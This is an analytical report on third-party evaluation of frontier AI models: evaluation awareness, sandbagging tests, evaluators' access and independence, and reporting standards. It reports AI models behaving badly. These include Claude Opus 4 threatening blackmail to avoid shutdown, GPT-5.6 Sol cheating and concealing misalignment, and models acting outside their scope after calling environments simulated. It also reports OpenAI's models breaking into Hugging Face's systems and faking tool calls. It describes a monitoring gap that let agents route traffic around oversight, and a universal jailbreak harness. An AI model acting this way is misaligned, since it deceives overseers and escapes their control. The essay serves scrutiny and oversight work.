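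OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about how an answer will be graded, rewarded or monitored. How much harm this does depends on the test. If a test checks whether a model can write in capital letters, it hardly matters that the model is thinking about the unit tests for its code. In a test of programming ability, the same thoughts could lead it to write code for the tests instead of the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) introduced a narrower category, oversight gaming, for cases in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A language model identifies these cases by reading the reasoning, so its judgement can't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

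Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard it is to interpret a model's awareness of being tested. The model's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. It expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate could mean the model was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was less visible. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this uncertainty could complicate METR's reassurance that the model misbehaved openly.

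Even when GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to recognise a test, it often misunderstood what was being measured. In one sandbagging assessment, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Such misunderstandings can still distort the results. A model that thinks a sandbagging test is a test of obedience may change its behaviour to suit that test, and the evaluator then learns little about how it would normally behave.

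The rates are also hard to compare across reports. Apollo's figures for GPT-5.5 alone vary by a factor of two.

| System card | GPT-5.5 | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22.1% | none |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 43% | 16% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 27.7% | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The versions of GPT-5.5, the mix of tests and the reasoning settings may all have differed. The last row compares both models at the same setting, and GPT-6 Astra reached 50.6% at its highest setting. Comparing GPT-5.5's 22.1% from the first card with GPT-5.6 Sol's 16% from the second suggests a modest fall, but the like-for-like comparison shows a drop of almost two-thirds. An awareness rate therefore needs a baseline model from the same round of tests.

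Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given the model's high awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period. A lack of warning signs in a model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform covertly and concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such sandbagging reliably.

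A model can also be wrong when it calls its surroundings a test. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced the model's actions. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. An evaluator therefore shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said its environment was simulated.

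It is useful to recalculate the result without the samples in which a model shows awareness of being tested. OpenAI did this when it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model voiced awareness. Visible awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, although this check can't remove samples in which a model noticed the test but didn't mention it.

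### Artificial scenarios

Critics object that tests like Apollo's rely on contrived situations. In a July 2025 report described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers found that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. The researchers compared this work to 1970s studies that were too quick to credit apes with sign language.

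The article's best-known example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that the team kept closing off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach its goal. Apollo found that goals stated in GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced how deceptive the model was, which lends the objection some support. A model that sandbags after being told "your only goal is X" may mostly be following instructions.

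Researchers who run such tests reply that these are stress tests, meant to show what a model will do under particular conditions, not how often it will do so in normal use. Lynch added that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Others said the criticisms don't apply to every study. The AISI report also acknowledges this, and credits one study, in which a model changed its behaviour to avoid retraining, with a strong control condition.

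Apollo's sandbagging test has a control and a measurable outcome, so it avoids two of AISI's criticisms. The test is artificial, which weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. A model that sandbags in a contrived scenario has at least shown that it can and sometimes will, whereas a model that doesn't may have behaved well because the scenario was so obviously a test. José Orallo, an evaluation researcher at Cambridge, argues that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. Researchers can't answer those questions with one contrived scenario, but they could begin to answer them with a series that varies the strength of the incentive and the realism of the setting.

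Evaluators are now trying to make the scenarios more realistic and to measure how realistic they are. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants, and tested whether the models sabotaged safety research and whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. In its replay of coding tasks, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But sandbagging tests are harder to make convincing than replays of real work, because they have to give the model a reason to fail.

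## The evaluator's access, independence and freedom to publish

Apollo gave the short testing period as one reason it could conclude little about GPT-6 Astra's alignment. Readers need such details of the evaluator's arrangement with the developer to interpret the result. A third-party report should therefore state which version the evaluator tested, for how long and with what information. It should also state who paid, who could edit or block the report, and what the evaluator left out.

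Reports need to state who paid for the evaluation and who had editorial control, because "third-party" can describe very different relationships. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones "second-party". Much of METR's work falls between the two, because developers give it access but don't pay it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and labels 12 of them as partnerships. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

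### METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. The two sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. It could publish anything based only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

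Readers can reasonably infer that METR stands by what it published. The post describes frequent cheating and attempts to conceal misalignment, findings that a company using the review to protect its reputation would have wanted removed. METR has also published criticism based partly on confidential material. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

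Readers can infer much less from the reports they don't see. Suppose evaluators complete ten evaluations, seven reassuring and three alarming, and developers block two of the alarming ones. Readers then see eight reports, of which seven (88%) are reassuring, when the true share is 70%. Each published report may be accurate, but together they make the results look more reassuring than they were. METR's account gives no sign that OpenAI has ever blocked a report, but readers usually can't tell whether a developer has used its right to block.

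OpenAI's right to block publication may have covered METR's main conclusion, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, because that conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores. If those scores were still confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the opposite conclusion.

Evaluators can help readers by listing what they removed. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts made to its GPT-5 evaluation report after OpenAI reviewed it. They included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the cuts affected the conclusions or tone. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but they can judge whether cuts of this kind were likely to matter.

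### How access limits a claim

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before. The table gives their main features.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and versions without safeguards | Further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability of each output token | The model's internal activations, and full control over how to train it further |
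| Information | System prompt, topics left out of training, and brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Contents of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

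The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Actual evaluations have often been much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which falls short even of AL1.

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous biology. An evaluator who had a week and could only send prompts can claim that a week of prompting did not draw out the capability. With AL2 access, the evaluator could train the model on a few dozen correct answers. If the score on other questions rose to 70%, the model probably had most of the knowledge already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. If the score stayed near 20%, the evaluator would have stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that the model lacks the capability. AL3 access would also let the evaluator look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations.

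Deeper access can also make a score more precise. If a question has a one-token answer and the model doesn't reason first, the token probabilities show its exact chance of answering correctly. Reading them once is as precise as running the question an unlimited number of times. In Miller's example of 100 questions, this would cut the standard error of the estimated score on similar questions from 5.0 points to 2.9. Token probabilities would help little with an agent whose success depends on hundreds of steps.

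METR's access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself was close to AL1. Besides the final and "railfree" versions, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. The post doesn't give the number of days METR had. Listing what an evaluator received is more useful to readers than giving a single access level, because an evaluator may have AL2 access to the model but less time than AL1 includes.

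Pre-deployment evaluations can't establish some claims. METR points out that they can't show whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its practices. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

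An evaluator can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an evaluator with full access to a model's internals might still have only the company's word that this is the model it uses. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, such as after a major change to the system. Some of these researchers work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of the problem but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

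### Who pays the evaluator

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Evaluators disagree about whether to take such money. METR takes none, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, on the model of larger, established industries. Fees could let the field grow without depending on a few donors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so donations can support a large evaluator, but they may not support a whole industry.

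A fixed fee doesn't directly reward a favourable finding, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Free model access creates a similar but weaker dependence, because the developer can withdraw it. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

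### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In a pilot in early 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that METR found. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting could route an agent's traffic around it. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model could not have discovered this.

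Wider access does not guarantee more freedom to publish. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

After several chief executives backed embedded evaluation in September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organizations. The table compares the five conditions with the terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. That evaluation was not embedded, so it did not have to meet the conditions, but the comparison shows how much more they require than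 an ordinary outside test.

| Condition | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Independence, with full editorial control, no significant business ties and no payment that depends on the findings | METR took no payment, but OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can report their disagreements | Apollo Research also tested the model |
| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with a time limit on redactions and set grounds for them | METR disclosed its access and terms, but OpenAI could block some conclusions |
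| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Donations fund METR, but OpenAI controls access to its unreleased models |
| Access equal to that of senior employees who assess similar risks | METR had remote access to the model and some written information |

The signatories would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is the easiest of these grounds to abuse, since a company could apply it to almost any internal detail. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the evaluator state whether each redaction affects the report's conclusions, which is a useful check.

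Charnock, Williams and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings but not the fact that an assessment took place. In the earlier example of ten evaluations, readers would at least know that two reports were missing. An exit clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would not meet the signatories' condition on publication. They themselves favour detailed public reports at least every quarter, with guarantees that developers can't block the findings.

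### What an evaluator can reasonably withhold

Developers have legitimate secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, notes that exact replication may be infeasible if it would expose sensitive methods or infrastructure that a company can't share securely. Even token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works with several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

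Evaluators are targets for theft as well. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes limiting the damage from a leak by giving each unreleased model an animal codename and showing its outputs only to the researchers evaluating it.

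Some test material is dangerous to publish. Questions and correct answers about making weapons would help someone trying to make one, and a full account of a successful jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards) would let others repeat it. Other material is harmless but loses its value once published, because of contamination.

ISED distinguishes between what should go to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to developers. The table applies this distinction to four kinds of material.

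| Material | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results, general method and limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working jailbreaks | High-level description only | Yes, over a secure channel | Yes, so that it can fix them |
| Hazardous questions and answers | How experts wrote and checked them, perhaps with harmless examples | Only after vetting, and if they need them | Only after vetting, and if it needs them |
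| Test items kept for future models | Description only | Yes, if they run the tests | Preferably not |

ISED does not state the last entry explicitly, but the entry follows from ISED's concern about contamination. The developer is best placed to fix a jailbreak but could also train on the test items. An evaluator should therefore give the developer the details of a vulnerability without handing over the whole test, as far as testing on the developer's servers allows.

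*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that businesses using a model learn how it performs in their own setting without receiving the developer's trade secrets. The company under assessment and the body that oversees the evaluator would receive the full findings.

These reasons for secrecy justify withholding details much more than withholding conclusions. An evaluator can usually report that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. A developer that would have let the evaluator report that a safeguard held should normally let it report that the safeguard failed.

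### Whether companies act on the findings

Publishing a finding does not ensure that anyone fixes the problem. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper, Singh and colleagues classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

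For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a model change or new safeguard, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of those findings that companies ignored, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some fixes happen in private at first. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious problems METR found in its monitoring. The figure probably overstates inaction most where confidentiality agreements are strictest. Casper also signed the Evaluator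 Forum's letter and co-wrote both papers on access described above, so he was already known to favour stronger outside scrutiny when he came to the analysis.

Even so, the result is a serious criticism, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed a problem privately or didn't fix it at all. Casper, Singh and colleagues recommend formal rules for responding to findings and checking the remedies, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a version that companies could adopt now. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts, with a deadline and a responsible person for each, and the evaluator would return to test whether the fixes work.

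## What reporting standards require and what reports disclose

Third-party evaluators mostly decide for themselves how much to disclose about their methods and terms of work. Since 2025, researchers, companies and governments have issued at least seven documents that ask for such disclosures. The documents differ in whom they address, which tests they cover and which of the problems described so far they mention.

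### Seven documents

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, the standard for reporting developers' chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers how well a report describes an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation, so a weak test can earn full credit if the developer describes it fully. Their paper also summarises Audit Cards (2025), an earlier proposal for reporting the conditions of an evaluation, such as the evaluator's computing resources, its access to data and any independent review of the work.

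The American and international guidance developed together. In December 2025, CAISI hosted members of the International Network and industry representatives in San Diego to look for practices they agreed on. In January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, third-party evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. The network published a list of agreed practices in February, which reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July the network published a full guide, its first according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Because of this shared history,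 agreement between the American and international guidance is weak evidence that a practice is right.

The network's July guide still cites the January draft of NIST AI 800-2. In November 2026, CAISI released a draft on another kind of test, the uplift study, which measures how much access to a model improves what people can do. That draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI).

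OpenAI's playbook appeared in May 2026, and Evaluation Cards followed in June. According to Angulo and colleagues, the Evaluation Cards format is based on 52 papers and 10 interviews, and software can read the completed cards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out requirements for evaluations in an appendix, is the only one of the seven tied to a legal duty.

| Document | Issuer and date | Force | Whose reports | Tests covered |
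|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Researchers, 2025 | Proposal | Evaluators' | AI evaluations in general |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, Appendix 3 | Experts convened by the European Commission, July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Developers' | Evaluations of models that pose systemic risk |
| STREAM, version 1 | Researchers, August 2025 | Voluntary | Mainly developers' | Chemical and biological benchmarks |
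| NIST AI 800-2 | CAISI, January 2026 | Voluntary, draft | Anyone's | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents |
| Playbook | OpenAI, May 2026 | A company's recommendations | Third parties' | Capability, comparison and safeguard tests |
| Evaluation Cards | Researchers, June 2026 | Voluntary | Anyone's | Published benchmark scores |
| Best practice guide | International Network, July 2026 | Voluntary | Third parties' | Automated tests, mostly of capability |

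### Differences in coverage

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers automated tests, which the network chose because new evaluators are likely to run them first. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and propensities, as well as uplift studies and assessments that need specialist judgement. It also excludes advice on building a new test or interpreting the results. Most of the third-party work described in earlier sections therefore falls outside its scope, including METR's time horizons, AISI's simulated network attacks and Apollo Research's sandbagging tests. For agents, the network refers readers to the NIST draft, a METR protocol and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

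The table compares STREAM's checklist, OpenAI's playbook and the network's guide on the main items a reader needs.

| Item | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The threat, and which results would rule the capability in or out | Which of three claims the test supports | The objective and what the test measures |
| Harness | Elicitation techniques, including any harness | Harness, tools and changes between tests | Prompts, settings and code version, but agent harnesses are out of scope |
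| Budget | Resource limits and number of runs | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Reasoning effort and number of trials |
| Contamination | No criterion | Checks made and their effect on the score | A factor in choosing a benchmark |
| Refusals | Active safeguards and the effect of refusals | Number of samples affected | Whether safeguards were on, and attempts to bypass them |
| Reward hacking | No criterion | Which successes were disqualified, and why | Problems found and how the evaluator dealt with them |
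| Broken tasks | Quality control of the grading criteria | Checks made | Inspection of test items where possible, and problems found |
| Sandbagging | No criterion | Checks for sandbagging and evaluation awareness | Evaluation awareness, if the model expresses it |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Not requested | Yes |
| Independence | No criterion | Not requested | Not requested |

OpenAI does much better than the other two at covering the ways an agent can distort a score, but it doesn't ask for margins of error. An evaluator could follow its whole list and still publish GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as 11.3 hours without giving the interval of 5 to 40 hours.

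Unlike the playbook, STREAM covers how human experts scored, what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. Angulo and colleagues designed their form to accompany a STREAM record, and it could fill STREAM's gap on contamination. They deliberately left out reward hacking that targets the scorer, so an evaluator who used both would still need a separate record for that.

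None of the three calls for disclosing who paid the evaluator or who could block the report. Audit Cards, ISED's advice and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions each cover some of this information.

The other documents are harder to compare with these three. The last part of the NIST draft covers analysing and reporting results. Evaluation Cards have a single line for contamination, which the evaluator completes before the run, so the card can't record that an agent found an answer during the test. The EU appendix sets goals instead of listing items to report. As the International Network notes, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Broadly, the result should come from the thing being tested rather than a flaw in the setup, it should hold in real conditions, and someone else should be able to get the same result. A developer could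 hardly demonstrate any of these without describing its harness and budget, but the goals don't specify how much detail is enough.

### Developers' own reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed check of developers' reports. It compares STREAM with the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025 for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. All three came out before STREAM, so a low mark means that a report lacks information, not that the developer broke a promise.

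For most of the tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to comment. STREAM lists 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and Reed and colleagues count 23 in their summary. Of those 23, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of the 16 were each met fully by at least one. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

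The figure of 16 overstates how well the companies report on individual tests, because it combines the best treatment of each criterion from any test in any of the reports. No single test came close to 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied for one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

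The companies often left out different things, so each could have improved its report by including the kind of information a competitor had already published. For example, all three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

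The same test shows how a small choice of method can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer and used a slightly different set of questions. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between the two. OpenAI could not have flagged the difference in its report because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

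None of the three reports gave an example test question, a full account of the elicitation, or concrete results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest to the last by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it didn't state how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level. It also reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, even in redacted form, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. With so few questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

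Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of what matters. This is a bigger problem for judgements about whether a description was detailed enough than for plain omissions, such as a missing confidence interval. They covered three reports in one field, and reports may have improved since. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

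### An audit that includes third-party reports

Angulo and colleagues studied a wider range of documents: 12 system cards, 19 papers introducing benchmarks and 7 third-party reports. Two outside coders took the first capability score in each document's main text and recorded whether the document reported each of eight items fully, partly or not at all. A member of the research team settled disagreements. The table gives the number of documents that reported each item in full.

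| Item | System cards | Benchmark papers | Third-party reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and other elicitation details | 0 of 12 | 4 of 19 | 1 of 7 |
| Scores for separate groups of tasks | 0 of 12 | 12 of 19 | 3 of 7 |
| Direct contamination | 0 of 12 | 2 of 19 | 0 of 7 |
| Derivative contamination | 0 of 12 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 7 |
| Temporal contamination | 0 of 12 | 3 of 19 | 0 of 7 |
| Distributional contamination | 0 of 12 | 3 of 19 | 0 of 7 |
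| Acquired contamination, where it could occur | 0 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| Whether others can generate fresh test items | 0 of 12 | 4 of 19 | 0 of 7 |

Benchmark papers disclosed the most overall. They reported elicitation more often than system cards did, the opposite of what Angulo and colleagues had predicted. Third-party reports did better than system cards on three items, but only slightly on two of them. One of the seven third-party reports gave full elicitation details, but with so few reports, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. It was the only one of the 19 system cards and third-party reports to do so. If both types were equally likely to give full details, that one document would be a third-party report 37% of the time.

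The sample therefore can't show whether outside evaluators disclose more than developers do. It does suggest that a report isn't thorough just because an outsider wrote it, as does the Kimi K3 assessment, which doesn't name the harness used.

The audit's best-known figure, 13%, is the share of documents (5 of 38) that met its standard for complete reporting on elicitation. To meet it, a document had to identify its harness and give at least two of four further details: the harness version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. The figure is commonly described as the share that reported their elicitation budget, but a document could qualify without giving one. Counting partial reporting, 92% of the documents disclosed something about elicitation.

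The 13% also depends on how the research team settled disagreements over 11 documents. In each case, one coder thought the authors had identified the harness and the other did not. The adjudicator marked all 11 as partial. If all 11 had counted as complete, the share would have been 42%. The adjudicator knew that the team had predicted a figure below 25%, but worked through the disputes in random order without seeing running totals, and recorded a reason for each decision.

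The coders disagreed often throughout the study. In the main part, they gave the same mark 65% of the time. Kappa, a better measure, is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. When one coder marked some of the documents a second time, kappa between the two rounds was 0.84, so a person can apply the rules fairly consistently and still disagree with others.

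Kappa can be low even when coders read the rules the same way, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each mark "absent" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of documents. This explains the kappa of zero for derivative contamination, where the coders agreed on 79% of documents and nearly every mark was "absent". The scores for acquired contamination and for separate groups of tasks were low because the coders read the rules differently. Depending on how the disputes were settled, the share of documents that fully reported acquired contamination could have been anything from 0% to 45%.

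The finding that no document addressed all five types of contamination is much more secure, because no document fully addressed derivative contamination, and settling the coders' disputes differently would not have changed that.

Choosing the first score in each document was fair to short papers with one evaluation but may have been harsh on system cards, which can cover dozens. A company might describe its most important test carefully and its first one briefly. The rule suits Angulo and colleagues' aim of measuring typical practice, but a study of best practice would need a different one.

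Evaluation Cards, the largest survey by number of results, applied its format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in reporting. The sample is too large for a few companies to account for the gaps. But a missing field could mean either that the evaluator skipped a check or that they did it and didn't report it.

### What is binding at the end of 2026

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models. The evaluations must include adversarial testing and use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine these companies from August 2026.

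The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that describes how they assessed its risks and why they consider them acceptable. With some exceptions, they also agree to bring in independent evaluators and to pass on those evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows.

The EU rules specify part of what a developer must report to the regulator, but not what a third-party evaluator's report must contain. The full model report goes to officials rather than the public. An outside evaluator could omit its budget and its handling of reward hacking without breaching any duty of its own under the Act, though the developer might then struggle to show that the evaluation was rigorous.

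The American commitment is newer and, because it is voluntary, has less legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The terms Reuters describes cover who does the checking and when. They don't specify what an evaluation report must include, and an auditor could review a company's controls without testing a model.

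California comes closer to regulating public reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers can meet that requirement without disclosing the harness, the budget or the number of refusals.

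### Who should write the rules

OpenAI says it wants its playbook to inform national and international standards, which would let a company help set the rules for testing its own models. Industry has contributed to other guidance too. NIST credits CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations for the practices in its draft, and the experts McCaslin and colleagues consulted on STREAM included some from AI companies.

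Some of OpenAI's advice runs against its interest in looking safe. OpenAI asks evaluators to use the strongest credible attack, and its example is a test in which AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that reapplied the pattern after each block.

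Other parts of the playbook are easier for a company to exploit, such as OpenAI's warning that a test can overstate a problem if the attacker's budget is too large. The warning is correct, but a company could use it to dismiss an unwelcome result, especially if nobody agreed on a realistic budget beforehand. The playbook also omits payment and the right to block publication, the two subjects on which a developer and an evaluator are most likely to have different interests.

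Companies should contribute technical advice on reporting standards, because they know things about their models that outsiders would take a long time to discover, such as how much GPT-5.5 gains from compaction. But other people should have the final say, particularly over independence and the choice of a realistic attacker. Evaluators shouldn't have the final say alone either, because they have interests of their own. Two of STREAM's eight authors worked at METR and two at SecureBio, and both organizations sell or supply the kind of expertise that more demanding standards would require.

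### Forms without checks

An evaluator could also complete a form without doing the work it describes. Angulo and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot verify their form, and warn that a standard reduced to ritual "would be worse than none". A reader may trust a score marked "transcripts reviewed" more than a score with no such statement, even if the reviewer only skimmed a handful of transcripts.

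Even an honest review can miss something if the model has tampered with the record. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained faked tool calls, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. Most of the tampering they found was small in scale and easy to spot, but they could not rule out that some had succeeded without leaving a trace.

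The best reply is to ask evaluators for claims that someone could later show to be false. "Two people read 60 of the 400 transcripts, chosen at random, and found three cases of reward hacking" can be checked against the stored logs, whereas "We checked for reward hacking" commits the evaluator to very little. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of both the tests and the automated marking, which makes such checks possible. Where the details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body examine them and provide a statement for the report. These measures make false statements riskier for the evaluator, though still possible.

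### Rules that age

Detailed rules can go out of date quickly because new models appear every few months. Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy of contamination had four types when Angulo presented it in July 2026 and five in the next version.

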